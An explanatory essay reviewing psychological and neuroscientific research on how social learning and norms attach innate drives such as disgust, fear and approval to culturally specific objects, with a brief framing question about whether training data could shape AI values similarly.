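# How culture directs innate drives toward particular objects, and whether training data could do the same for AI

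## Innate drives, learned concepts and the claim about culture

People are born with drives such as hunger, fear and a liking for other people's approval, but what satisfies or offends these drives differs a good deal between societies. Disgust at food is an easy example. A disgusted person wrinkles the nose, pulls back the upper lip and may feel sick. People in very different societies recognise this expression, but the foods that provoke it vary. Pork disgusts many observant Muslims and Jews, and beef disgusts many Hindus. Fried insects are an ordinary snack in parts of Thailand and Mexico but disgust most Americans. A ripe blue cheese, prized in France, can seem like spoiled milk to someone who grew up without dairy food.

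Psychologists have argued for more than a century that other people do much of the work of directing our innate drives toward particular objects, through example, teaching and enforcement. The idea now interests AI researchers too, because developers train models on large amounts of human writing and want to know whether the right documents can shape a model's values as well as its knowledge.

In *Body, Psyche, and Culture*, Haidt, Rozin and colleagues (1997) argue that humans have to learn what to eat because they are omnivores. A koala eats only the leaves of a few eucalyptus species and doesn't need to learn this, but humans, like rats and cockroaches, must find out which of a great many possible foods are safe. The paper also distinguishes disgust from dislike of a taste. Americans refuse a fried cockroach because of what it is, whatever its flavour. Disgust also spreads by contact, so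 people will eat a potato that has touched a vegetable they dislike, but not one that has touched a cockroach. The reaction therefore depends on what a person thinks the object is or where they think it has been.

An innate drive is an unlearned tendency to find some kind of outcome good or bad, such as food when hungry, pain, or the approval of others. Its target is the particular thing, act or idea that the drive becomes directed at in a given person. Pork, for example, is a target of disgust for some people but not others. A reward function, a term from machine learning, is whatever assigns value to outcomes, as opposed to knowledge of how to bring them about. In a chess program, the reward function is the rule that scores checkmate as a win, while what the program has learned about openings is knowledge.

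"Innate" here means only "unlearned". Carruthers defends this usage in *Innateness in Mind* against the philosopher Paul Griffiths, who wanted scientists to drop the word because it conflates developing the same way in many environments, belonging to the whole species, and being a product of natural selection. Griffiths pointed out that real traits often have one of these properties without the others. Carruthers treats all three as evidence that a trait is unlearned, not as the meaning of the word. Unlearned traits can still change. For example, people dislike bitter tastes without having learned to, but many come to enjoy them.

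*Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality* (Chudek and Henrich, 2011) defines culture as information in people's heads that affects their behaviour and got there through social learning, which means learning by watching or hearing others or being taught by them. It defines a norm as a learned standard of behaviour that a community shares and enforces. Socialization is a looser term for the whole process by which parents, teachers and peers bring a newcomer, usually a child, to act and feel like a member of the group.

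### The learning part and the steering part of the brain

In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, connects this idea to anatomy by sorting brain regions by whether they learn from scratch. More than 90 percent of the brain's volume does, including the cortex, the striatum, the amygdala and the cerebellum, and Byrnes calls this the Learning Subsystem. Its learning rules are innate but its starting settings are random, so its output is useless to the animal at first (it might cause a twitch) and becomes helpful as experience adjusts the settings. The rest, basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which contains reactions that the genome specifies directly. When the body is short of food, for instance, this part produces hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reduces fertility and growth.

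The steering system steers through its reward signal, and innate drives, in this picture, are the components of the brain's reward function. In an example Byrnes admits is oversimplified, a human brainstem might reward high social status and a squirrel's might reward burying nuts, so two roughly similar learning systems would acquire very different habits.

The steering part has no direct access to the concepts that the learning part builds. A mouse flees from an expanding dark blob overhead because its brainstem has a crude detector for one. Evolution could not have routed that circuit through the visual cortex, since the cortex learns from scratch and nothing fixes in advance which neurons will represent a hawk. Byrnes lists grades, debt, popularity and soy sauce as concepts with the same problem. Pork is another, so when someone feels sick at the thought of it, a learned concept has somehow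 become connected to an innate reaction.

Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes a mechanism for this. Small circuits in and around the amygdala and striatum take in whatever the person is thinking about and learn to predict an innate reaction. When a spider skitters across the floor, a brainstem detector responds to the movement by triggering the jitters and drawing attention to the spider, so the circuit learns to link the jitters with spiders rather than with whatever the person was daydreaming about. Later, just hearing that there is a spider behind the chair is enough to trigger the jitters. Byrnes is very confident about this component but much less confident about the specific social drives built on it, including the drive for others' approval, which Byrnes later named Approval Reward.

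*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) adopts the same division and offers some anatomical support for it. Recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort neurons by their active genes, show the greatest variety of types in the hypothalamus, the brainstem and other deep regions, although the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. The cortex mostly repeats the same cell types. This is roughly what one would expect if the cortex stores what is learned from experience and the deep regions contain hundreds of special-purpose circuits. Stimulating particular groups of cells in those regions can also cause thirst, itch or nausea in rodents. This fits Byrnes's picture, but we can't tell from a count of cell types how much of what an adult wants comes from those circuits.

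Byrnes, Chen and Macosko all reject comparisons of this scheme to the discredited "triune brain", in which a rational new layer sits on a primitive reptilian core, because the earliest vertebrates already had both parts and the steering part holds drives behind compassion and curiosity as well as thirst. The division between the two parts also doesn't separate nature from nurture, since the genome specifies the learning rules and puberty changes the priorities of the steering part.

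Culture is a process rather than either of these two parts, and it can be called a second system on top of the innate drives only in that sense. The same cortex learns what a hot stove does and what a grandmother thinks of pork, but only the second lesson is cultural. Much of the process happens between people, at dinner tables and in schools, rather than inside any one brain.

Byrnes and Millidge differ on how much of culture's influence on values has to pass through reward. Byrnes's series page, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, traces every human desire, even the desire for justice, directly or indirectly to the innate reward function. Beren Millidge's *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) gives language and imitation a larger role. Millidge thinks culture and past behaviour largely determine how a person's value concepts relate to one another, while innate rewards help decide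 which of them feel good or bad. Millidge also thinks these concepts can come to influence behaviour through verbal association and through copying what others endorse. The two views may be closer than they look, because "indirectly" could include some of these routes. The difference would matter for AI because, if association and copying can install a value by themselves, training on text might be enough. Otherwise, the AI would also need some reward for the text to build on.

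### The claim in four premises

Put as an argument, the claim about culture runs:

1. Innate drives leave their objects partly open.
2. Learning fills the gap.
3. Much of that learning comes from other people, in organised ways.
4. The result is often a new end, and not only a new means to an old one.

Haidt and colleagues report that young children will put almost anything in their mouths, including faeces, and that the full disgust response, with its worry about contamination, appears only around age 5 to 7. They also cite a review of about fifty cases of feral humans, none of whom showed disgust. This evidence is suggestive but probably weak, since such children had missed out on nearly everything else as well. Late onset doesn't prove that disgust is learned, because some unlearned traits also mature late, and Carruthers concedes that researchers find it extremely hard to tell learned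 traits from late-maturing ones.

Disgust, however, clearly attaches to some kinds of object more readily than others. Most things that disgust Americans are animals, animal parts or animal waste, and plants rarely disgust them. *Cultural and biological evolutionary perspectives on disgust* cites a survey by Dan Fessler and Carlos Navarrete, who concluded that taboos on meat outnumber other food taboos across cultures and that aversions to meat are easier to condition than aversions to other foods. Paul Rozin has argued that a few triggers, such as faeces, vomit and rotting flesh, are universal, according to Queen Mary University of London's history pages. But even a universal trigger might be learned. Infants eat faeces, as Rozin points out in Emotion Researcher's *On The Origin of Disgust*, and they stop because of toilet training, a cultural institution found everywhere.

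Learning can also fill the gap without culture. Someone who falls ill after eating oysters may never want them again, without being taught to avoid them. The third premise therefore needs its own evidence, and Chudek and Henrich provide some from ethnography. They report that the incentives that sustain cooperation, such as a person's reputation, also sustain food taboos, ritual practices and rules about clothing. A person can learn to avoid an animal because eating it brings a bad reputation, even if the animal is harmless. Such learning is "organised" in the premise's sense because a child in the community gets the same correction from many people over years, and would get it from strangers too.

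### Means, ends and public behaviour

The fourth premise is the most ambitious, and dinner-table observation is a poor test of it. Imagine three people who decline pork. One thinks it carries parasites, and would happily eat it if convinced that it was clean. This person wants what everyone wants, to stay well, and has picked up a belief about how to do so. Culture has changed a means. Another finds the meat revolting and would leave it on the plate even if it were certified safe and nobody else were home. For this person avoiding pork has become an end. The last one likes bacon, eats it when travelling, and refuses it at home because the family would be scandalised. Here culture has changed only what the person does in public. (Strictly, refusing is a means too, to staying on good terms with the family. But pork tastes as good as it ever did.)

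To tell whether a refusal is an end or a means, one has to remove the original reason for it, or the audience, and see whether the refusal persists. Haidt and colleagues describe something close to the first test. Americans are often reluctant to eat chocolate fudge shaped like dog faeces, or to drink apple juice from a brand-new bedpan, although they know that neither can contaminate them. Their aversion persists without the danger, so it looks much more like an end than a means, but this doesn't show how they acquired it.

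In *The psychology of ultimate values*, Rigoli (2021) formally sketches how a means might become an end. The sketch starts from "basic values", which are experiences that feel good or bad innately, such as food, pain or admiration. The brain then looks for a general rule of life that tends to produce good experiences across many settings. In Rigoli's example, Alexander the Great chooses between conquest, philosophy and luxury, with made-up probabilities of reward for each choice on the battlefield, in the palace and in the public square. Conquest scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9. If the three settings are equally common, that averages about 0.73, against about 0.37 for either alternative, so Alexander settles on conquest. He then follows that rule everywhere, even in the palace, where drinking has a 0.6 probability of reward and rallying the nobles for war has only 0.4.

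That willingness to give up reward is a useful sign that something is valued as an end. But the model assumes that the chosen rule takes over, so it describes the change more than it explains it. An acquired incentive is an outcome that was neutral at first and that people later want or avoid for its own sake. In research on animal learning, the wanted kind is called a conditioned reinforcer. An example is a token that animals will work for once they have learned to associate it with food. How people acquire values is less clear, and Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, complain that the literature on values has neglected the psychological mechanisms by which culture shapes them.

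### Earlier versions: McDougall and Dewey

Most of this argument is old. In *An Introduction to Social Psychology* (1908), William McDougall defined an instinct as an inherited disposition to notice objects of a certain class, feel a particular emotion on perceiving them, and act, or at least want to act, in a particular way. McDougall thought experience can change what triggers the instinct and what movements follow, but the emotional core stays the same for life. For example, birds on an uninhabited island show no fear of the first men to land there, but once the men start shooting, the sight of a man comes to trigger the same fear that the bang of a gun does.

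In people, this process produces what McDougall called a sentiment, a system of emotional dispositions organised around the idea of some object. (The notion came from Alexander Shand, as The Psychologist notes.) McDougall's example is a child with a violent father. At first the child fears each outburst, then the father's presence even when he is calm, and eventually the mere thought of him. Anger, disgust and shame may also become attached to the idea of the father, and by then the child hates him. This is a good description of how a drive gets a target, but it rests on anecdote and introspection, and a child could come to hate a violent father without any influence from culture.

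McDougall would also have disagreed with a strong reading of the fourth premise. He held that instincts set the ends of all activity and that intellect is only a means to those ends. In his view, the child's hatred has a new object, but all its force comes from fear, anger and the other instinctive emotions.

The American philosopher John Dewey gave other people a much larger part. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he held that "the meaning of native activities is not native; it is acquired." An infant's rage is a physical spasm until somebody responds to it, and those responses help turn it into sulking, revenge or indignation. A child who hits older playmates gets hurt, while one who hits smaller children discovers power. Dewey called the idea that anger remains a single force throughout "a lazy mythology". He thought even hunger feels different in different company, unless a person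 is close to starving.

McDougall and Dewey disagreed about what stays constant. The disgust face supports McDougall's view, since the expression stays the same while the objects that provoke it change. Dewey could answer that a facial expression is only part of an emotion, and that small children who make the face at a bitter taste don't yet have the rest of disgust.

Dewey's main argument was that native instincts are practically the same everywhere while customs differ greatly, so instincts alone cannot account for the differences. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that teaching and imitation account for them. Two groups with identical instincts might also come to differ if, say, meat spoils in a day in one valley and keeps all winter in the other.

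## How people come to want something for its own sake

People in the valley where meat spoils in a day might avoid meat in the evening only because they know it makes them ill, or they might come to find evening meat revolting in itself. Rigoli and Lennon try to explain how the second happens.

In a model of choice borrowed from computer science, a person imagines a tree of possible actions and outcomes and draws on two kinds of knowledge. The transition function represents the person's beliefs about what leads to what. For a child in the kitchen, opening the fridge might lead to a chocolate bar with probability 0.9. The reward function gives each outcome a number, say 0 for an open fridge and 10 for chocolate. Opening the fridge is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the child learns that the chocolate is gone, the transition function changes and opening the fridge is worth nothing. If the child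 instead came to enjoy an open fridge with or without chocolate, the reward function would change and the open fridge would become an acquired incentive.

Some outcomes have an innate reward value. Rigoli and Lennon include food, water, sexual partners and pain, along with social motives and cognitive ones such as curiosity. In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2025) supports including social motives by pointing out that very young children help adults and seek bonds with them in every culture studied. Rigoli is less sure that curiosity is innate, and thinks later work might reclassify it as acquired.

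Even the value of food depends partly on learning. Rigoli describes a 1992 experiment in which Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then let some of them eat their fill. When the lever no longer delivered anything, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones. They had only eaten this food while hungry, so they couldn't know it would be less enjoyable when they were full. When the lever delivered food again, the full rats tried the food and soon stopped pressing.

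### Conditioned reinforcement and the devaluation test

In a standard experiment on conditioned reinforcement, rats repeatedly see a visual cue shortly before getting food, until they salivate at the cue. The experimenter then gives them a lever that produces the cue but no food, and they press it repeatedly. They seem to have come to like the cue, but they might instead be pressing because they expect food to follow, in which case the cue would be only a means to food.

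Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, separated these explanations by making rats averse to the sugar they had been trained with. The rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. They were then given the sugar water with lithium chloride, which made them sick and put them off it. Finally, they got a lever that produced only the cue. A rat that wanted the cue only for the sake of the sugar had no reason to press the lever, but the rats pressed it anyway. This is called a devaluation test. It removes one reason for a behavior to see whether the behavior continues, as certifying pork as clean would for someone who refuses to eat it.

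The cue still depends partly on the food, though. In experiments by Robert Rescorla, animals learned that a visual cue came before food, and then that a tone came before the visual cue, with no food in this second stage. After the food lost its value, the animals stopped reacting to the visual cue but went on reacting to the tone. Rigoli concludes that the visual cue was partly a means and partly an end, while the tone had become fully independent of the food. If people work the same way, spoiling the original reward might least affect the incentives furthest removed from it, such as a title or a school prize. But Rescorla measured reactions to the tone, and nobody has yet tested whether animals will work for such a tone after the food loses its value. It is also unclear how much training the effect needs. Animals keep pressing a lever for food that has lost its value after long training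 but not after short training, and the same may be true of pressing for a cue.

The usual formula for how a cue gains value is the Rescorla–Wagner rule:

V(new) = V(old) + α × [R − V(old)]

V is the value of the cue, R is the value of the reward that follows it, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Each pairing closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the two values. If the cue keeps appearing without the reward, R is 0 and the cue's value shrinks. Psychologists call this extinction, and it happens to acquired incentives in the laboratory. In ordinary classical conditioning, however, an extinguished reaction often returns in a new place or after some time, and Rigoli suspects that acquired incentives do the same. People's ethical values also seem to form mostly in childhood and adolescence and change little afterwards, which the formula alone does not predict.

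Conditioned reinforcement also works with punishment. Rats avoid a lever that produces a cue they associate with electric shock, and they prefer options that signal no shock is coming. The safety signal is relevant to the claim about culture because much of what children learn from others is how to stay out of trouble, and obeying a rule might come to feel good the way the safety signal does. This is a guess, since researchers haven't shown that animals want the signal for its own sake.

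According to Rigoli, evolution produced animals that work for a useless cue because planning takes a lot of effort. A chess player can't follow every line to the end of the game, and a hunter can't trace every consequence of every step. It is easier to treat whatever usually leads to food or safety as good in itself. But the acquired incentive can persist after the conditions that made it useful are gone.

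Rigoli and Lennon apply this to French serfs in the High Middle Ages. The local lord took part of the harvest and also ran the courts, so a disobedient serf could expect punishment. In their account, repeated punishment led serfs to value obedience to authority for its own sake. The example is hypothetical, and it doesn't pass the test that the rats passed, because the same history is also consistent with a serf who ignored every rule as soon as the lord was away.

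Their account of how values change over time has a similar weakness. After the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, the surviving peasants could bargain harder with their landlords. Rigoli and Lennon, following some historians, say that the peasants came to want freedom, and they cite the revolts of the following decades. But the peasants may have wanted freedom all along and only then seen a chance of getting it, which would be a change in the transition function. It seems plausible, as they argue more generally, that when conditions change, people have new experiences of reward and punishment that push their values in a new direction, while imitation of one another slows the change.

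### Learning what to want by watching

People can also learn to want something by watching what happens to someone else, which Rigoli and Lennon call vicarious conditioned reinforcement. In a 1976 study by S. J. Arenson, some children performed an action and then saw a visual cue followed by a reward. Others only watched this happen, and a control group saw neither cue nor reward. Later, both the rewarded children and the watchers were more likely than the control group to do something that produced the cue, even without a reward. Rigoli and Lennon add that tales and rumours can have the same effect, so a child who hears Little Red Riding Hood can learn to value shrewdness without facing danger firsthand.

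They treat this process as established, but Rigoli is more careful in a later paper. Nobody has made the reward unappealing and then tested whether the watchers still want the cue, so the watchers may have wanted it only for the reward that usually followed.

In imitative incentive learning, a person works out what somebody else wants and starts to want it too, without needing any reward. The best evidence comes from a 2008 study by Douglas Greer and Jessica Singer-Dudek of children aged 3 to 5. The children first did a task in which each correct answer earned a plastic disc, and the discs did not improve their performance. They then watched other children receive discs, but could not see what those children were doing to get them. When they did another task for discs afterwards, their performance improved.

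A follow-up, *Peer presence and the emergence of conditioned reinforcement from observation*, used strings and toothpicks with three preschoolers. The experimenters put the objects in a cup beside the child, who wasn't allowed to have them, either in front of an empty chair or with another child present. Only the version with the other child made the children willing to work for the objects, so being denied something isn't enough by itself to make a child want it.

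Because the children had never seen the disc lead to anything else, Rigoli concludes that they wanted it for its own sake. That may be too strong, because they could have wanted it as a means to something else. A disc that an adult hands to other children could look like a sign of the adult's approval, or a way of being like the others.

Other evidence is weaker. In one experiment on "goal contagion", people who read about someone trying to earn money then pursued money harder themselves, but only if they already cared about money. The story activated an existing goal rather than creating a new one. In another experiment, people made choices on behalf of a stranger, and their own preferences shifted toward the stranger's. But they had received feedback on every choice, so the stranger's approval may have worked as an ordinary reward.

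### Other people's choices as a pseudo-reward

Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020) modeled imitation mathematically in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*. Participants chose repeatedly between two abstract symbols, one of which won a point more often than the other (70 percent of the time against 30 in the first experiment). On some trials they saw which symbol another player chose, but not whether that player won. The other player was really a computer program that picked the better symbol 80 percent of the time in the skilled condition and 20 percent in the unskilled condition.

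The researchers compared three models of what a learner does with such a demonstration:

- Decision biasing: the demonstration nudges the learner's next choices but leaves the learner's own valuation of the symbols alone.
- Model-based imitation: the learner builds a separate picture of what the other player prefers and consults it when choosing.
- Value shaping: the demonstration directly raises the learner's own valuation of the chosen symbol, as if the learner had won a point with it.

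The update rule for value shaping is:

Q(d) ← Q(d) + αᵢ × [1 − Q(d)]

Q(d) is the value the learner gives to the demonstrated option, and αᵢ is the imitation learning rate. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a 1, the value of a win, in place of the reward, which explains the name pseudo-reward.

A learner might value symbol A at 0.2 and symbol B at 0.1, with an imitation rate of 0.3 (all made-up numbers). When the other player picks A, its value rises to 0.2 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.44. The best-fitting version of the model also lowers the option the other player passed over, as if it had lost a point, so B falls to 0.1 + 0.3 × (−1 − 0.1) = −0.23. The model turns the gap between the two values into a probability of choosing A. With a typical-looking setting for how strongly choices follow values (β = 3, ignoring any tendency to repeat one's own choices), that probability rises from about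 57 percent to about 88 percent.

In experiments with 24 and 44 participants, value shaping fitted people's choices best when the other player was skilled. It also fitted best in a reanalysis of an earlier study with 302 participants. One reason is that a demonstration continued to influence several later choices, whereas decision biasing predicts that the influence fades after the first. When the other player was unskilled, a model with no imitation usually fitted best. Participants also gave more weight to their own wins and losses than to the other player's choices.

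Participants never saw the other player's results, but Najar and colleagues suggest that they could still tell whom to ignore because people trust a player who tends to choose what they already think is best. A model with this feature fitted the data better in the first two experiments.

None of this shows whether people came to value the symbol as an end. Rigoli objects that the symbols always led to points and money, so seeing someone choose A may just have taught people that A pays. Najar and colleagues acknowledge a related limit: in a single-step task, adding a bonus to the reward, raising the option's value and raising the probability of choosing it are equivalent. The formula describes well how imitation accumulates, but its Q combines an option's value as a means with its value as an end.

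### Does group opinion change what people value?

Brain imaging is another way to test whether people who conform have really changed their minds or are only saying what others expect. Psychologists call the first private acceptance and the second public compliance. Letting people answer anonymously may not separate the two. Zaki, Schirmer and Mitchell (2011), in *Social Influence Modulates the Neural Computation of Value*, cite a review of nearly 100 studies that found no difference between public and anonymous conformity, even where people went along with plainly wrong answers that they probably didn't believe. Zaki and colleagues instead looked for a change in brain regions that track value.

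Fourteen young men rated the attractiveness of 180 women's faces from 1 to 7. After most ratings, they saw an average supposedly given by several hundred other men. The experimenters had made these averages up, setting some 2 or 3 points above or below the participant's own rating. About half an hour later, the men rated the faces again in a scanner, without seeing the group's ratings. Among faces they had first rated as equally attractive, ratings rose by 0.10 points where the group had been more favourable and fell by 0.33 where it had been less favourable. The gap of 0.43 points was a medium-sized effect (d = 0.62).

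Two brain regions involved in reward, the nucleus accumbens and the orbitofrontal cortex, also responded more to the faces that the group had supposedly liked. To check this, the researchers used a separate task, in which the men won money, to locate areas that respond to reward. Within those areas, the difference held in the orbitofrontal cortex and the right accumbens but was not reliable in the left accumbens.

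Klucharev, Hytönen and colleagues (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning Signal Predicts Social Conformity*, scanned people as they learned a group's opinion of a face. Disagreement with the group produced a response in the rostral cingulate zone and the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. The response resembled the prediction error in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. A larger response predicted a larger later shift toward the group's opinion.

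Zaki and colleagues take their result as evidence of private acceptance. It makes it less likely that people were only pretending to agree, but the sample is small and activity in these brain regions can be interpreted in more than one way. If agreeing with others is itself rewarding, as the 2009 study suggests, a face that the group liked might excite the accumbens because of the group rather than the face. In an interview with the Cognitive Neuroscience Society about a similar study of food preferences, Erik Nook and Jamil Zaki described one of their brain measures as a marker of how much people value consensus. The orbitofrontal cortex is ambiguous for another reason. Rigoli cites work on rats in which this region helped when a cue was a means to food, but not when the rats wanted the cue for its own sake.

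Gregory Berns and colleagues (2010) found the opposite in a study of teenagers and music. The teenagers moved their ratings of songs toward the songs' popularity, but there was no matching change in the accumbens or orbitofrontal cortex. Activity rose instead in regions that the researchers linked to anxiety about rejection. The teenagers gave their second rating within seconds of the first, which may have made them more inclined to go along with the group.

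The effect on faces doesn't last long either. In *Conformity to the opinions of other people lasts for no more than 3 days* (Huang, Kendrick and Yu, 2014), Chinese students rated faces, saw a supposed group average and rated them again later. The group's influence was still there after one and three days but had gone after seven days and three months, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*. The researchers see this as a real but short-lived change in private opinion. But a single number on a screen is a very weak cultural influence compared with growing up among people who find pork disgusting, which exposes someone to the same message for years.

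### Chili, meat and snakes

Chili pepper is a harder case than the cue or the disc, which started out neutral. Its burn comes from a chemical that activates pain receptors, and small children dislike it. In work from 1980, Paul Rozin and Deborah Schiller studied how people come to like chili, partly in a Mexican village where nearly everyone ate it. Children there got small amounts in their food, saw older people enjoy it, and in time began to add it themselves. People who like chili still feel the burn, which is much of what they like about it.

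The village's dogs and pigs regularly ate chili-flavoured scraps but did not come to prefer them to plain food. They experienced the same pairing of burn and nourishment as the children, so direct conditioned reinforcement is probably not enough, at least for dogs and pigs. The children also saw that people around them wanted chili, which fits imitative incentive learning. Approval for eating like a grown-up may have helped too. Rozin has also suggested that people enjoy the burn as they enjoy a roller coaster, because their bodies react as if to danger while they know they are safe. Whatever starts the habit, someone who adds hot sauce to lunch when eating alone seems to want the burn for its own sake.

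People who once liked meat can come to find it disgusting. Rozin, Maureen Markwith and Caryn Stoess (1997) compared people who had given up meat for moral reasons with people who had done so for their health. The moral vegetarians found meat more disgusting, gave more reasons for avoiding it and avoided a wider range of animal foods. To the researchers' surprise, they did not dislike the taste of meat more than the health vegetarians did. This is the same difference between disgust and distaste as in the fried cockroach example.

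The comparison can't show whether the moral belief or the disgust came first, since squeamish people might find the moral arguments for vegetarianism more convincing. In 2003, Daniel Fessler and colleagues found that moral vegetarians were not especially prone to disgust in general, and concluded that the moral belief leads to the disgust at meat.

It is less clear how a belief could make someone want something for its own sake. Rigoli doubts that verbal instruction is a separate way of acquiring incentives. Being told to value something might work by linking it to approval, or by revealing what the speaker wants, and nobody has shown that instruction alone can turn a neutral outcome into an end in itself. Rigoli also speculates that people reach abstract values by generalising. Someone who has come to enjoy religious services, traditional clothes and obeying their parents might conclude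 that they value tradition. The vegetarians seem to have gone in the opposite direction, from a principle about animals to a feeling about bacon, though pictures of slaughter may also have contributed to that feeling.

Some targets are easier to acquire than others, and fear of snakes is an example. Rhesus monkeys raised in a laboratory usually have no fear of snakes, but they can learn it by watching a frightened monkey. In experiments from 1989 and 1990, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed such monkeys videotapes edited so that the same terrified reaction seemed to be to a toy snake in some and to flowers in others. The monkeys that saw the snake tapes became afraid of snakes, but those that saw the flower tapes did not become afraid of flowers.

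Monkeys learn to fear snakes much more easily than flowers, and the difference seems specific to fear rather than a result of paying less attention to flowers. When Cook and Mineka used the same sorts of images as signals for food, the monkeys learned about flowers as well as they learned about snakes. The monkeys still had to learn to fear snakes, but something unlearned made this easier. Disgust seems to work similarly, since people acquire aversions to meat more easily than to other foods.

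This limits the claim about culture without refuting it. A community that wants its children to fear snakes can probably rely on a few frightened faces, while one that wants them to fear flowers would need to do more. It might still succeed, since years of warnings provide far more exposure than a few videotapes, and people do learn to fear recent inventions such as electric sockets. The monkey results also complicate Rigoli and Lennon's statement that there is no evidence of vicarious conditioned reinforcement outside our species, because learning fear from another animal's fear is at least closely related to it.

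### The haircut

A person who gets the same haircut as an admired celebrity may come to like the haircut for its own sake, in which case it has become an acquired incentive. Or the person may see it as a way to be liked and gain prestige, in which case only the transition function has changed. Rigoli and Lennon say that nobody knows which of these happens when people copy someone with prestige, or when each happens, and they ask researchers to find out. One way would be a devaluation test, which would check who still wants the haircut after the celebrity is disgraced and it brings only mockery.

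## Norm psychology: learning a community's rules and wanting to follow them

In a village that forbids pork, neighbours may scold people who eat it, gossip about them or stop helping them, whereas in most places nobody is punished for not copying a celebrity's haircut. Chudek and Henrich argue that people evolved a norm psychology, a set of mental capacities for learning a community's norms, following them and enforcing them on others. One of these capacities is internalization, or following a norm as an end in itself and not only to gain rewards or avoid sanctions. Someone who had internalized the ban on pork would keep refusing it after the neighbours stopped caring.

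### Why humans might have evolved to follow norms

Chudek and Henrich's account has two stages. The first begins some time in the last two million years, when our ancestors started to build up know-how that no one could have invented alone, about tools, fire and poisonous plants. As this knowledge became more useful, so did the ability to learn from others. Copying also made people who lived together behave alike, which put anyone who behaved differently at a disadvantage. If everyone in a band uses the same gesture to warn of a viper, a newcomer who uses a different gesture, however good, may get somebody bitten. Natural selection therefore favoured people who noticed what most of their group did and adopted it, perhaps even as an end in itself. This stage did not require punishment, because people who failed to coordinate were worse off anyway.

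Enforcement came in the second stage, along with larger-scale cooperation. If a group digs a well, someone who didn't help can still drink from it. Some groups found ways to discourage this kind of free riding, such as punishing free riders or refusing to help anyone with a bad reputation. In those groups, people who quickly learned the local rules and followed them did better than people who didn't. Chudek and Henrich think this is why we feel guilt or shame when we break a norm, pride when we live up to one, and anger when others break it. Internalizing norms would also have helped, because someone who weighs up each temptation separately will sometimes miscalculate, for example by thinking that nobody is watching, and the damage to their reputation may far outweigh what they stood to gain.

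Groups with more cooperative norms then spread at the expense of others, by winning wars, having more children, attracting migrants or being imitated. Chudek and Henrich call this cultural group selection. As more people lived in such groups, genes suited to living by norms also spread.

Formal models support many of these steps, but the account is a reconstruction, and its dates are very uncertain. Chudek and Henrich say it is an open question when humans came to depend on accumulated culture. It may have happened fairly recently or hundreds of thousands of years ago.

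### Why useless norms can last

The same pressures can sustain a norm that does no good at all. Suppose that digging the well costs each digger c, that everyone gets a benefit B from the water whether they dug or not, and that the group imposes a cost s on anyone who shirks. In a large group, where one person's work hardly affects B, the payoffs are:

- Digger: B − c
- Shirker: B − s

A person is better off digging whenever s is larger than c. B is the same whether or not they dig, so it does not affect the choice. If the group enforced a pointless custom that was as burdensome as digging, people would have the same reason to follow it, even if B were zero or negative. Chudek and Henrich's examples of harmful norms include reshaping infants' skulls and eating the dead in a way that spreads disease.

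But somebody has to punish rule-breakers, which takes effort and makes enemies. A person who digs but leaves the punishing to others is also free riding. Chudek and Henrich describe several ways around this problem. Refusing to help someone with a bad reputation is easy and may even save effort. A community can fund a police force that also punishes people who don't help pay for it. Some people may also punish rule-breakers because it advertises their good qualities to possible partners. All of these work as well for bad norms as for good ones.

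They also work only once a norm is common. One person scolding a village full of shirkers won't change much, so a norm has to start some other way, such as by chance or through an influential leader in a small group. Different groups can therefore end up enforcing different norms. The wish to be well thought of may be innate, but local norms determine what a person has to do to satisfy it.

*Modelling social norms* (Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez, 2024) reviews a model by the economist George Akerlof in which a burdensome norm survives because people who break it lose reputation. The loss is proportional to the share of people who believe in the norm. Suppose that following the norm lowers a person's well-being by 3 units and that the disapproval of the whole community would lower it by 5. If 80 percent of people believe in the norm, breaking it lowers well-being by 5 × 0.8 = 4 units, so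 even someone who thinks the norm is silly will follow it. If belief falls below 60 percent, the sceptics stop. Believers have an extra reason to continue, because acting against their own belief is uncomfortable.

In another model they review, by Damon Centola and colleagues, social pressure leads people who secretly dislike a norm both to follow it and to punish others for breaking it. A village might then look very devout although hardly anyone had internalized the norm. So we can't infer internalization from how many people obey a norm, or even from how many enforce it.

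### Sripada and Stich's model

Most researchers who think norm psychology is innate still use a model that the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed in 2006. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes the model as having two connected mechanisms, one for acquiring norms and one for acting on them.

When a girl sees her aunt scold a cousin for reaching into the shared bowl with his left hand, her acquisition mechanism detects the scolding and infers the rule behind it. This includes inferring whether using the left hand is always wrong or only at meals, and whether the rule applies to adults. The acquisition mechanism then passes the rule to the execution mechanism, which stores it, detects when and to whom it applies, and produces motives to follow it and to punish people who break it. In the model, the two mechanisms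 are innate, but the girl has to learn the rules. This would explain why every known society has norms although their content varies so much.

In this model, a norm is internalized once the execution mechanism has stored it. The motive to follow it then comes automatically, much as people who have come to find something disgusting automatically avoid it and worry about contamination. This differs from conditioned reinforcement, in which a cue gains value gradually through repeated pairings. If Sripada and Stich are right, one scolding might be enough to give the girl a new end. But the model assumes that storing a rule makes people want to follow it, without explaining how. Other theories have to explain where the motive comes from.

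An internalized norm can also conflict with a person's considered opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who sincerely supports feminism but still notices an urge to enforce sexist expectations. People don't always obey the norms they have internalized, either. Someone may want to follow the rule about leaving a 20 percent tip but decide to keep the money.

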